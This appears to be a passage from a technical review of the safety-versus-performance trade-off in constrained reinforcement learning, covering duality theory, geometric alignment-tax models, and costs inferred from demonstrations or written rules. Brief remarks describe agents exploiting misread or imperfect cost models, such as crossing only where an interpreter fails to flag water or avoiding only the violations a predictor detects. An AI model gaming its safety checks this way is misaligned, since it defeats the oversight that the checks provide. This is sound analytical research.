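Another function translates a sentence such as "do not reveal private data" into a cost. Training then uses a modified version of CPO, the algorithm from the robot experiments. Chua and colleagues tried the approach in a text-based navigation game and on a small language model. Their results show that the formulation can be used, but they don't establish that it works for frontier agents.

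The framework can handle rules that depend on earlier events because the state contains the whole conversation. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1 that makes later steps count for less, is more of a problem in long jobs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same violation at the start. A limit that suits a short dialogue could therefore permit serious harm late in a long job.

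Ray and colleagues anticipated critics' objection that constrained reinforcement learning, with its hand-written costs, moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its users intend) from the reward to the cost function. They answered that designers can learn a cost function from human data, just as they learn a reward function. They also conjectured that a learned constraint would transfer between tasks better than a learned reward. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to both. This is plausible for a rule about striking people but much less so for a rule about authority, because what an agent is authorised to do changes with every task.

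Because the mathematics is shared, the results that hold for any constrained Markov decision process carry over to frontier agents. The true price of safety is never negative, the trade-off curve is concave, and the multiplier at the optimum is the curve's slope. Absolute prohibitions, such as "never delete backups", need separate treatment because Paternain and colleagues' proof requires a policy that meets the limit with some margin, and no policy can do that when the limit is zero.

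Some lessons are even more general because they are arithmetic. Eckel and colleagues object that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. Suppose one agent leaves a stray file behind in 50 of 100 runs, at a cost of 1 each time, and another wipes a database once in 100 runs, at a cost of 50. Both average 0.5 per run, whether the agents are wheeled robots or language models. The finding that the price of safety depends on the threshold and the training algorithm is just as general, so a figure quoted without those two details means little.

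But qualitative findings can also fail to transfer, even from one set of simulated robots to another. The 2017 paper that introduced CPO reported that the algorithm enforced limits better than Lagrangian methods. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian methods did better, and Ray and colleagues inferred that their tasks were harder than the earlier ones.

### Which premises defeat which kind of transfer

The measured numbers do not transfer to frontier agents, and the hand-written cost function alone would be enough to prevent it. A frontier agent's price of safety includes the consequences of misreading the rule, which the simulator cannot measure because no misreading occurs there. Learning from scratch causes the same kind of failure. In the transport formula, $z$ would have to include "starts from a pretrained model", but none of the robots in these suites did, so there is no measured effect to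 reweight.

The published numbers are also wrong for frontier agents because the tasks were designed to make safety conflict with performance and the agents were trained with weak methods. Researchers could in principle correct for both problems. They could count how often a safety rule restricts what an agent does in real work and adjust the average, and they could train with better methods until the performance lost to safety stops shrinking. The tasks are also physical, which may or may not matter once the other differences are accounted for.

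The qualitative lessons carry over better, though each premise except weak training casts doubt on one of them. The control tasks were designed to put safety and performance in conflict, which weakens the case that safety generally reduces performance by a lot. They still support the narrower conclusion that the loss can be large where a rule blocks the best plan and tends to grow as more of the good plans are blocked. The control agents also learned from scratch, so an agent with prior training may not have to cause harm to learn to avoid it. If costs are learned or interpreted, meeting the threshold no longer shows that an agent is safe, because the threshold applies to the cost model's score. If software has no equivalent of a slightly longer route, safety and performance may not trade off gradually on individual tasks. None of the five premises affects the arithmetic about averages or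 the need to report the threshold and the algorithm.

The suites provide almost no evidence on whether the price of safety grows with an agent's capability. They vary the robot's body and the number of obstacles, but the agent controlling the robot always starts with no prior knowledge.

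## What theory says about the price as capability grows

Suppose an agent chooses among plans and a rule forbids some of them. A weak agent's best plan breaks the rule and is worth 10, while its best safe plan is worth 6, so the price of safety is 4. A stronger agent's best safe plan might be worth 14. Its price is then 1 if its best unsafe plan is worth 15, but 16 if that plan is worth 30. In both cases, the stronger agent picks the best plan it can find and does better than the weak agent with or without the rule. So we can't tell from how well an agent optimises whether its price is higher or lower than a weaker agent's.

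Write $U(c)$ for the value of the best plan of any kind at capability $c$, and $S(c)$ for the value of the best safe plan. The price is

$$p(c)=U(c)-S(c)$$

The price of safety rises with capability when $U$ grows faster than $S$ and falls when $S$ grows faster. A coding agent can improve its safe plans by learning to build realistic test data, and its unsafe plans by learning to find passwords that colleagues left in old files.

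Even a very simple model of capability can give either answer. Let a more capable agent be one that considers more plans, half of them safe, and let a plan's value have nothing to do with its safety. With 100 plans, the agent takes the best of 100 without the rule and the best of 50 with it. The expected price then depends on how the values of plans are distributed:

| Values of plans | 10 plans | 100 plans | 10,000 plans |
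|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| Exponential, with a mean of 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Heavy-tailed: a share $1/x^2$ of plans is worth more than $x$ | 1.6 | 5.2 | 52 |

In the first row, the price falls to zero because there is a best possible outcome, and a strong agent can get close to it using only safe plans. In the last row, a few plans are worth far more than the rest, and the rule forbids the best one half the time. The price in that row grows without limit in units of value, but settles at about 29% of the value the agent would get without the rule. If the most valuable plans are also more likely to be unsafe, the price is higher in every row.

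### The zero duality gap

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* contains the best-known theorem about constrained Markov decision processes. The duality gap compares two ways of solving the same constrained problem. A trainer can look for the best policy that meets the limit, or can subtract a penalty for cost from the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and solve the resulting unconstrained problem. For any multiplier, the best penalised score is at least as high as the true constrained optimum, and the duality gap is the smallest such difference over all multipliers. It doesn't measure how much reward is lost by meeting the safety limit, though the title is easily misread as a claim that none is lost.

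The two stronger agents from the plan example both have a gap of zero but very different prices, which shows that the gap has no bearing on the price. Suppose each agent may use its unsafe plan in at most 5% of runs. The first agent's best average is then 0.05 × 15 + 0.95 × 14 = 14.05, so its price is 15 − 14.05 = 0.95. Its best penalised score with multiplier $\lambda$ is the larger of $15-\lambda$ and 14, plus $0.05\lambda$. This is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it also equals 14.05, so the gap is zero. For the second agent, the best average and the smallest penalised score are both 14.8, the latter at $\lambda=16$. Its gap is also zero, but its price is 15.2.

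The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and a policy that meets every limit with some margin. It also assumes that the agent can use any policy, including random mixtures. The proof represents each policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. Reward and cost are weighted sums of those shares, and any average of two achievable sets of shares is also achievable. The problem therefore becomes a linear program, for which the gap is known to be zero.

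A real agent can only use policies that its neural network can represent. If the network can come within $\varepsilon$ of any policy, the remaining error is at most

$$\bigl(B_0+\|\lambda\|_1B\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $B_0$ and $B$ are bounds on the reward and on all the signals together, $\lambda$ holds the multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction multiplies the network's error by 100, and at 0.999 by 1,000, so the guarantee is weak for agents that plan over long jobs.

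Paternain and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that had to cross a river on a grid. The short route used an unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When they merged neighbouring squares so that the agent couldn't tell them apart, the gap widened, and an agent with a very coarse map failed to learn a working policy. A more expressive network can therefore lower a measured price by removing part of the constrained agent's shortfall. But it may also improve the unconstrained agent, so the measured price could rise or fall overall.

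*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that solving a constrained problem is no harder than solving an ordinary one, apart from finding the multipliers, which is fairly simple. This result is about how hard it is to find the best safe policy, and that policy may still earn very little reward.

The result also fails in a case that matters for agents outside a simulator. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a designer who doesn't know exactly how the surroundings respond to an action and wants the limit to hold for every response in some range. In its worked example, the gap is zero when the range is a single value and positive otherwise. When the gap is positive, tuning a penalty no longer guarantees the best safe policy, so the measured price may include another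 shortfall.

### Young's geometric theory

A theory needs assumptions about what makes an agent capable before it can make predictions about capability. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) bases its assumptions on how language models store information. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers called a representation, whose length, $d$, is the model's width. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model encodes a concept as a direction in the $d$-dimensional space of representations, and moving a representation along that direction makes the concept stronger.

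Young assumes that safety has such a direction, $v$, and that each capability has one too, $c$. Safety training pushes the representation by a small amount $\delta$, whose length may not exceed a budget $B$. The budget stands in for the usual penalty that keeps a model's behaviour close to what it was before. The gain in safety, $\Delta S$, is the part of the push that points along $v$, and the change in capability, $\Delta C$, is the part that points along $c$. If the angle between the two directions is $\alpha$, the most safety that a push can buy at a given change in capability is

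$$\Delta S=\Delta C\cos\alpha+\sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta C^2}$$

This curve is part of an ellipse, and Young proves that for every point on it, some push reaches that point. When the angle is a right angle, the ellipse becomes a circle, and a push straight along $v$ gives the full amount of safety without changing capability.

The central quantity is the tax rate. For a single capability it is

$$\tau=(v\cdot c)^2=\cos^2\alpha$$

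when both directions have length 1. For several capabilities, it is the squared length of the shadow that $v$ casts on the space they span. If training must leave capability exactly as it was, the largest possible gain in safety is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$. At a tax rate of 0.25, about 87% of the full gain is still available for free.

Young suggests that developers could measure these directions before any safety training to predict which capabilities it will weaken. At present they train the model, check its benchmark scores, adjust the settings and try again.

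### The sign of the tax

The tax rate is the same whether safety and capability point in the same direction or in opposite directions, because it is a square. The table uses the formula above with a budget of 1.

| Angle | Tax rate | Capability change at maximum safety | Safety gain with capability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | +0.5 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
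| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The tax rate is 0.25 whether the angle between the safety and capability directions is 60 or 120 degrees, but pushing for maximum safety raises capability by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120. The rate therefore measures how far a change in safety must also change capability, but not whether capability rises or falls. The sign is lost because Young uses the space spanned by a capability's direction instead of the direction itself, and gaining a skill and losing it lie along the same line.

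This leads Young to misinterpret the theory. Young calls angles near zero the "entangled regime" and describes it as the hard problem, where each gain in safety requires giving up nearly as much capability. But under the frontier formula, safety and capability rise together at an angle of zero, and the tradeoff is worst at 180 degrees. In Young's chemistry example, legitimate work requires the same knowledge as making dangerous compounds. If safety means removing that knowledge, the example fits an angle near 180 degrees.

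The price of safety is the difference in capability between two ways of training. The gain of 0.5 at 60 degrees is measured against the model before training, so it doesn't make the price negative. Using the whole budget for capability would produce a gain of 1, so the price of maximum safety is 0.5 at 60 degrees and 1.5 at 120 degrees.

Work on training methods confirms that the sign matters. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) proposes a method for making reasoning models safer that compares the direction in which each training step would improve safety with the direction that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, an ordinary safety step damages reasoning in proportion to the step's size. The method removes the conflicting part of the step, and a proof shows that the total damage is then zero or negative, apart from terms that depend on the square of the step size. But when the conflict is severe,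 little of the safety step remains, so protecting capability this way can slow progress on safety.

Young makes another surprising claim, about conflicts between two safety goals. Suppose that harmlessness and helpfulness have unrelated directions, but better reasoning makes a model more helpful and less harmless. Young argues that holding reasoning fixed removes this source of conflict and strictly improves the trade-off between the two goals. The relevant quantity is the cosine of the angle between them once reasoning is fixed:

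$$\cos\theta=\frac{\rho-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine before reasoning is fixed, and $a$ and $b$ are the two goals' overlaps with reasoning. With $\rho=0$, $a=-0.6$ and $b=0.6$, the cosine rises from 0 to 0.56, so the goals become more compatible. But the gains do not improve, because fixing reasoning is a constraint and can only remove options. With a budget of 1, the largest equal gain for the two goals stays at 0.71, and the largest gain for harmlessness alone falls from 1 to 0.8.

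### Tax rates in wider models

To get from geometry to growth, Young splits the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau(d)=\tau_0+R(d),\qquad R(d)=O(m'/d)$$

The irreducible part, $\tau_0$, comes from the tasks themselves and remains however wide the model becomes. Young's example is persuasive writing, which needs the same skills as manipulation: modelling what a reader believes, choosing an emotional framing and anticipating objections. The other part, $R(d)$, comes from packing far more concepts into a model than it has dimensions, which makes the directions of unrelated concepts overlap slightly. They overlap less in a wider model. The term $m'$ is the number of capabilities that overlap with safety only because of this packing.

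Whether the packing part shrinks therefore depends on how many such capabilities a wider model has. Suppose that a model of width 4,000 has 400 of them, so that $m'/d$ is 0.1. There are three growth regimes for a model four times as wide:

- If the number of capabilities stays at 400, the ratio falls to 0.025.
- If the number grows more slowly than the width, say to 800, the ratio still falls, but only to 0.05.
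- If the number grows in proportion to the width, to 1,600, the ratio stays at 0.1 and the packing part need not shrink at all.

The third possibility is plausible, since wider models can generally do more things. Developers can also make an agent more capable without widening the model, through longer training or better tools, and the formula has no term for either.

Young proposes measuring the tax rate for each task across a family of models that differ in width, then plotting it against width. If the curve for a task falls towards zero, its tax is accidental and should disappear in larger models. If the curve levels off above zero, part of the tax is irreducible. Young expects both kinds of task to exist, in which case optimists and pessimists about scaling could each be right about different capabilities.

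The test would be worth running, but such a plot has two weaknesses. It inherits the missing sign, so a curve that levels off at 0.25 could belong to a capability that safety training improves. The curve for a single task can also be much noisier than the rate $m'/d$ suggests. If a task has a true overlap $\gamma$ with safety and packing adds a random overlap $e$, the measured rate is

$$(\gamma+e)^2=\gamma^2+2\gamma e+e^2$$

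In a model of width 4,096, $e$ is typically about 1/64. With $\gamma=0.5$, the last term is 0.0002, but the middle term is 0.016 and can be positive or negative. The middle term is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so halving it takes a model four times as wide. Packing alone could make a task's tax rate drift up or down towards its limit, so a researcher would have to average over several models of each width. Plotting the signed overlap as well would fix the first weakness.

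### Evidence on the theory's assumptions

Young reports no experiments, and acknowledges that the links to earlier findings were drawn after the fact and that other geometric models would fit those findings equally well. One of the findings is that safety training restricted to a few directions leaves other capabilities nearly intact. In a model of width 4,096, an update confined to eight random directions affects about 8/4,096, or 0.2%, of a typical capability, and losses in the experiment Young cites were within 1%.

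The packing assumption has some independent support. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a small model that stores more features than it has dimensions and finds that the squared overlaps between features shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width, the rate Young uses. If overlaps cause most of a model's errors, its loss (the prediction error that training minimises) should shrink at the same rate. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.91 for real language models, close to the predicted 1, but cautions that this match doesn't identify what drives the loss throughout the network. None of this work measured overlaps between safety and a capability.

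Researchers can measure that overlap, though the answer depends on how they define safety. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) finds a safety direction by comparing a model's internal state when it refuses a harmful request with its state when it complies. It finds a reasoning direction by comparing correct solutions to mathematics and science problems with the model's own wrong ones. The paper reports the cosine between the two directions at each layer, which is close to what Young's test needs. However, every refusal follows one fixed template, and the paper warns that the safety direction may not capture the variety of natural refusals. It seems even less likely to capture a rule such as "do not exceed your authority".

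*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that safety has its own direction. It examines how training changes a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that produce the representations, and finds that updates that make the model helpful share many directions with updates that make it harmful. Filtering out the apparently unsafe directions also suppressed ordinary learning. Directions that overlap in the weights could still separate in the representations, so this isn't a direct refutation, but it suggests that the angle may be far from 90 degrees for many capabilities.

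The preprint *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports a change in correlation that is not evidence for Young's prediction, although it appears to show that the tax disappears once width is taken into account. The preprint finds that some benchmark scores move in opposite directions across model sizes, but move together once they are divided by model width. In the Pythia family, the correlation changes from −0.99 to +0.96. Dividing two scores by the same number can produce such a change by itself. If three models have widths of 1, 2 and 4, and score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on one test and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on another, the correlation is −1 before dividing by width and +0.99 afterwards.

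Young also lists limits that matter for agents. The theory describes small changes near the original model and behaviour averaged over many inputs. It leaves out attackers who search for the worst input, and Young expects the tax to be higher against them. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a model could move along that direction with little loss of capability even if the direction doesn't represent what people meant by safety.

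### A rival theory based on steering

*Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) also treats safety as a direction but reaches a different conclusion about unrelated tasks. It studies steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's representations while it runs, without retraining it. In the paper's theory, a steering vector of small length $r$ improves the desired behaviour roughly in proportion to $r$ and reduces helpfulness in proportion to $r^2$. Light steering therefore loses little helpfulness, but doubling the vector's length roughly doubles the improvement and quadruples the loss.

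The added vector does harm even on questions unrelated to safety, because it acts as random noise on the model's choice between right and wrong answers. In Young's theory, by contrast, a capability at a right angle to safety loses nothing. The two theories agree for very small changes, where a squared term is negligible, but differ for larger ones.

Wolf and colleagues tested their predictions by steering a model without safety training towards harmless and non-racist answers, and a safety-trained model in the opposite direction. The behaviour changed and the scores on knowledge questions and coding fell roughly as predicted. That gives their theory more empirical support than Young's, although it covers only steering and single answers.

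Their formula also hints at how capability might matter. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $P_0$ before steering, the probability afterwards is at most

$$\frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,k}$$

where $k$ grows with $r^2$. With $k=2$, a model that was right 70% of the time can be right at most 54% of the time, while one that was right 99% of the time can still reach 98%. Models that are very sure of the right answer could therefore pay less. But this is a ceiling on performance, so the actual loss may be larger, and a more capable model may need a different amount of steering.

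### Prices that change direction

A frontier agent has to satisfy many safety goals, and the costs of meeting them may grow at different speeds. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, models the effort needed to hold a fixed safety target for risk $r$ as

$$B_r(N)=a_rN^{\alpha_r}$$

where $N$ is a measure of capability, such as model size. The effort can be training data, computing power or lost capability, and the last of these corresponds to the price of safety. If the developer's budget grows in proportion to $N$, an exponent below 1 means that safety takes a shrinking share of it, and an exponent above 1 means a growing share.

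Canale proves that the largest exponent determines the long-run outcome, however small that risk's effort is at first. For example, if two risks require efforts of $0.1N^{0.5}$ and $0.001N^{1.5}$, together they take 10.1% of the budget at $N=1$, 2% at $N=100$ and 10.1% again at $N=10{,}000$. Someone who measured only the smaller models would see the share fall and expect it to keep falling. Canale shows that for sums of this kind, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the effort at larger sizes. The proof fails if the effort for some risk levels off or disappears as models grow. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. The exponents estimated from reduced experiments on open models are all below 1, but the theory implies that such estimates may be too low.

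Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2024 essay *safety tax functions* describes how the safety tax could change as capability grows, without assuming a power law. It compares the total investment a technology has needed in safety with the investment in its capability. Some problems are "once-and-done". For example, after engineers found error-correcting codes, they could keep applying them to noisy signals with little extra work. Others are ongoing, such as computer security, where every change to the underlying systems opens new ways to attack. Cotton-Barratt thinks a typical technology combines the two, so its safety tax rises to a peak while the main problem is unsolved and then settles at a lower level. For AI, he expects the peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. That is a judgement about research spending, and the task performance an agent loses to safety could peak earlier,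 later or not at all.

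## Experiments where the cost function is inferred or written in language

In the robot experiments described so far, the simulator told the agent about every violation during training. Some researchers keep the simulator but hide that signal, so the agent has to work out the rule from examples of good behaviour or from a sentence. It can then lose reward because the rule is restrictive or because it has misread the rule. Write $R_u$ for the reward of an agent trained without a limit, $R_t$ for one trained with the true cost, and $R_i$ for one trained with an inferred cost. The total loss is

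$$R_u-R_i=(R_u-R_t)+(R_t-R_i)$$

The first bracket is the price of safety when the cost function is known, and the second is how much that price increases when it is unknown. This split is fair only if both constrained agents break the true rule equally often.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers rules from demonstrations. For example, if a skilled driver could save time by cutting a corner but never does, the corner is probably forbidden. The main difficulty is that many rules fit the same demonstrations. A driver who always passes a pillar on the left may be obeying a rule or may just have a habit.

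SafeQIL, the method in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026), in effect treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, without recovering the safety rule itself. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ comes from the demonstrations. The robot learns from the task reward as usual in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty of $\log\phi(s)$, which is about −0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and −4.6 at 0.01. Training also lowers the robot's estimate of the future reward it can get from an unfamiliar state, using the estimate for a demonstrated state as the ceiling.

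For each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks, a person drove the robot by keyboard through 40 runs without violations. The robots learned from these runs and the task reward, but not the cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros compared SafeQIL with ICRL and VICRL, which infer an explicit constraint, and with SAC-GAIL, which only imitates the runs. Their unconstrained robot used soft actor-critic (SAC), which SafeQIL builds on. The table gives reward, then cost.

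| Task | SAC, no limit | SafeQIL | VICRL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle, level 2 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Point Goal, level 1 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Car Button, level 1 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car Push, level 2 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's best result is on Point Circle, where it kept 46% of the unconstrained reward while cutting cost by 92%. SAC-GAIL and one of ICRL's two configurations cut cost by 91% but kept only 20% and 14% of the reward, respectively. VICRL did better than all three, keeping 45% of the reward and cutting cost by nearly 99%.

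Papadopoulos and Vouros did not train a robot with the true cost, so their results do not give the second bracket directly. But the human's score limits how much of the loss the rule can explain. On Point Goal, the human earned 11.4 without violations, so perfect safety requires giving up at most 16.1 of the unconstrained robot's 27.5 points. SafeQIL gave up 22.2 and still had a cost of 34. At least 6.1 points, or 28% of its loss, were therefore avoidable. On Car Button the avoidable part is at least 77%. (This assumes that a robot could drive as well as the human, who may have had a better view of the scene.)

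Misreading the rule may not account for all of the avoidable loss, however. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, PPO-Lagrangian knew the true cost and still lost 99% of its reward on Car Button at level 1, so weak training could explain most of SafeQIL's failure there. On Point Circle, by contrast, the human's score understates what a robot can earn within a cost limit. Ji and colleagues' RCPO robot, also trained with the true cost, stayed within its limit and earned more than three times as much as VICRL or the human. The two studies trained their robots differently, but the comparison suggests that inferring a rule from a cautious driver can greatly reduce reward.

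When Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of demonstration runs on two of the tasks from 40 to 80, 160 and 320, nearly all the methods generally got worse. They suspect that the driver's habits changed between sessions, so that similar states were paired with conflicting actions. Examples of bad behaviour might help separate habits from rules. Chua and colleagues include such examples in their framework, including one from a text game in which a player drinks poison and dies.

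### Learning a constraint from a sentence

A written rule can specify which states are forbidden, if the agent understands it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built HazardWorld to test agents on such rules in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. In the grid version, an agent collects a ball, a box and a key among tiles of lava, water and grass. In the robot version, the agent drives to a goal in Safety Gym. Crowdworkers wrote 984 rules for the grid and 2,381 for the robot. Some rules cap the number of contacts with a hazard, some set a minimum distance from it, and some forbid a hazard only after an earlier event.

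Yang and colleagues' agent has two parts. For the grid, a constraint interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's surroundings as input, marks each visible square as forbidden or allowed, and predicts how many violations the rule permits. A policy network then uses this map to choose actions. They trained the interpreter first, on random walks with correct labels, because training both parts together risked training the policy on faulty maps. They then tested whether the agent could follow sentences it had never seen while collecting objects with new values. It earned up to 11 times as much reward as the comparison agents, and its violations were lower by a factor of up to 1.8.

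Those comparison agents received the sentence without an interpreter, ignored the rules or moved at random. Yang and colleagues also ran a test with the true maps, but only to see which parts of the policy network mattered. They don't report the gap between agents with true maps and agents with predicted maps, so their results show that an interpreter helps but not how much reward is lost to its errors.

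*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the specially trained interpreter with existing language models and did include agents trained on the true cost. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule to its essential meaning. A smaller model then turns the condensed rule and a short description of what the agent is currently doing into two lists of numbers. If the lists are similar enough, the agent receives a cost of 1.

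Lou and colleagues tested this on two grid layouts and three versions of a robot task, with 8, 16 or 24 hazards. The agent learned to be about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost, and on some tasks safer. They suggest that the extra safety came from the predictor's errors, since it may flag risky but permitted actions and so make the agent more cautious. On one layout, both constrained agents earned more reward than unconstrained PPO, because rewards there shrink with time and avoiding violations encouraged the agents to finish quickly. This gain from the constraint is again a sign that unconstrained PPO was poorly trained.

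The predictor caught 98.0% of violations on the layout where Lou and colleagues measured its errors, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, 25 alarms correspond to about 23 real violations, so a limit of 25 alarms would be slightly stricter than intended. But the rates may not hold once the agent has trained against the predictor, because the agent learns to avoid the violations that raise an alarm but not those the predictor misses.

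The wording of the rule also mattered. Without the condensing step, violations on the other layout rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per run, with little change in reward. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether each action broke the rule gave the lowest reward and the most violations. GPT-4 did better, but not as well as the full method. Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge the same rules.

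### From one sentence to a cost

Take the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", which Dong and colleagues use as a worked example. A programmer could write it as

$$c_t=\mathbf 1[s_t\text{ is grass}]\cdot\mathbf 1[s_k\text{ was lava for some }k<t]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the cost at step $t$ is 1 only when the agent stands on grass and has already touched lava. An agent that has only the sentence must work out this cost another way, and it can make errors at each stage.

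The sentence may not match the rule it describes. Yang and colleagues gave each crowdworker a rule to describe, and one wrote, "Do not touch the water or water will become risky." The rule was presumably that water becomes forbidden after the first contact. A literal reader would avoid water from the start and give up reward unnecessarily. In the lava example, "touch" could be read to include standing next to a tile.

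The system also needs a memory to apply rules that depend on past events, such as a rule that forbids grass after the agent has touched lava. Lou and colleagues' predictor compares the sentence with the agent's present situation, and that comparison doesn't show whether the agent touched lava ten steps ago. The predictor could flag all grass, which is too strict, or none, which is too lax. Yang and colleagues' interpreter has a component that stores past states, and it starts marking grass as forbidden after the agent has touched lava.

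Dong and colleagues compare the written rule with the whole run so far. They trained two encoders, one for text and one for sequences of states and actions, so that a run and a rule it breaks get similar representations. A similarity above a cutoff counts as a violation. This caught 98% of violations, but nearly one alarm in five was false. Accuracy also fell slightly on very long runs, where the encoder has trouble representing everything that happened.

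In the last stage, Dong and colleagues train a second component to assign smaller costs to the steps before a violation. The true cost arrives only when the agent steps on grass, which gives little indication that the earlier step onto lava mattered. In their example, the agent first crosses grass, which is allowed, and then receives a relatively large cost for stepping on lava. It then receives small, rising costs as it walks across bare floor towards the grass again. These costs are useful guidance, but the written constraint permits stepping on both lava and bare floor. An agent trained on these costs may avoid lava altogether, even when it has no need to cross grass later.

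### How much misreading adds

Dong and colleagues provide the closest comparison of true and inferred costs. They wrote over 200 rules for a grid task and a robot task, with a hand-written checker for each rule. They trained three constrained methods with the true cost, with the full inferred cost, and with an inferred cost that is applied only when the system detects a violation. One method, CPPO-PID, is PPO-Lagrangian with steadier multiplier updates. The table gives reward, then the share of runs with a violation. Unconstrained PPO earned a reward of 2.55 on the grid task, with violations in 88% of runs, and 0.23 on the robot task, with violations in 32%.

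| Task and method | True cost | Inferred, at violation only | Inferred, spread over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 2.71 / 61% | 2.57 / 56% | 2.70 / 28% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 2.00 / 40% | 2.00 / 52% | 2.01 / 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 1.53 / 58% | 0.79 / 43% | 1.52 / 48% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.22 / 26% | −0.62 / 35% | 0.23 / 19% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 0.35 / 35% | −0.08 / 29% | 0.36 / 11% |
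| Robot, FOCOPS | −0.63 / 41% | −0.63 / 23% | 0.02 / 10% |

The agents in the last column violated fewer rules than those trained with the true cost and earned about as much or more. This doesn't show that misreading is harmless, because the full inferred cost also included warnings before a violation, while the true cost applied only at the moment of violation. A hand-written cost with the same early warnings might have worked just as well.

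The middle column removes this advantage, so it is a better test of misreading. Compared with using the true cost, reward was lower in four of the six cases and equal in two. Violations fell in four cases and rose in two. With PPO-Lagrangian on the robot task, the agent lost 0.85 points relative to unconstrained PPO, and 0.84 of that came from replacing the true cost with the inferred one. It also broke the rules more often, so the lost reward did not make it safer. With FOCOPS on the same task, the agent lost 0.86 points, none of it from the replacement.

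The share of the price due to misreading therefore ranges from none to nearly all within a single task, depending on the training method. Some of that range is noise, since results varied a lot between training runs. Safety was also poor, with even the safest agent breaking its rule in a tenth of its runs. A violation ended the run and forfeited any further reward, so even unconstrained PPO training discouraged violations. This makes the first bracket, the price of the rule itself, look smaller than it would if an agent could break the rule and continue.

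*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) gives a more optimistic result for a cost learned from an evaluator's judgements of whole runs. The evaluator judges only runs that look new, which saves effort. The paper reports near-optimal performance across several domains, comparable to training with a known cost. Because the evaluator judges the agent's own behaviour during training, the learned cost can adjust as that behaviour changes, which a cost learned from a fixed set of demonstrations can't do.

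### Why the experimenter still needs the true cost

An agent trained on an inferred cost shouldn't be scored on the same inferred cost. If the interpreter doesn't classify shallow water as water, an agent that crosses only at the shallows gets a perfect score.

Something similar happened on Point Goal. With one configuration of ICRL, Papadopoulos and Vouros's robot earned a reward of 23.2, or 98% of the 23.6 that unconstrained PPO earned with the same settings. But the true cost was 62.6 with the inferred constraint and 61.0 without it, so the constraint did not make the robot safer, and comparing rewards alone would have missed this.

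These experiments also use the true cost before the final scoring. Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned their methods to improve the trade-off between reward and true cost, and Dong and colleagues used correct labels to choose their cutoff for violations. Lou and colleagues never gave their agent the true cost, but they needed it to count violations and measure the predictor's accuracy. A developer without the true cost could not choose these settings as well, so the published results may understate how much misreading adds in practice.

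In the text experiments, researchers could check the agent because they had a precise rule for every sentence. For a workplace rule, the nearest substitute is to have people who understand the rule judge a sample of the agent's actions without relying on the model that supplied the training cost. If those people disagree about what counts as a violation, the measured price will depend on whose judgments the experimenter uses.

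## Language models trained under a learned cost model

Since 2023, researchers have trained language models to be as helpful as possible while keeping the score from a cost model below a limit. These experiments are closer to frontier agents than the robot experiments are, because the language models are pretrained and the cost model learns from human judgments.

They build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to make a pretrained model useful. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. It gives each answer $y$ a score $R(y)$ and predicts that people will prefer answer A to answer B with probability

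$$\sigma\bigl(R(A)-R(B)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

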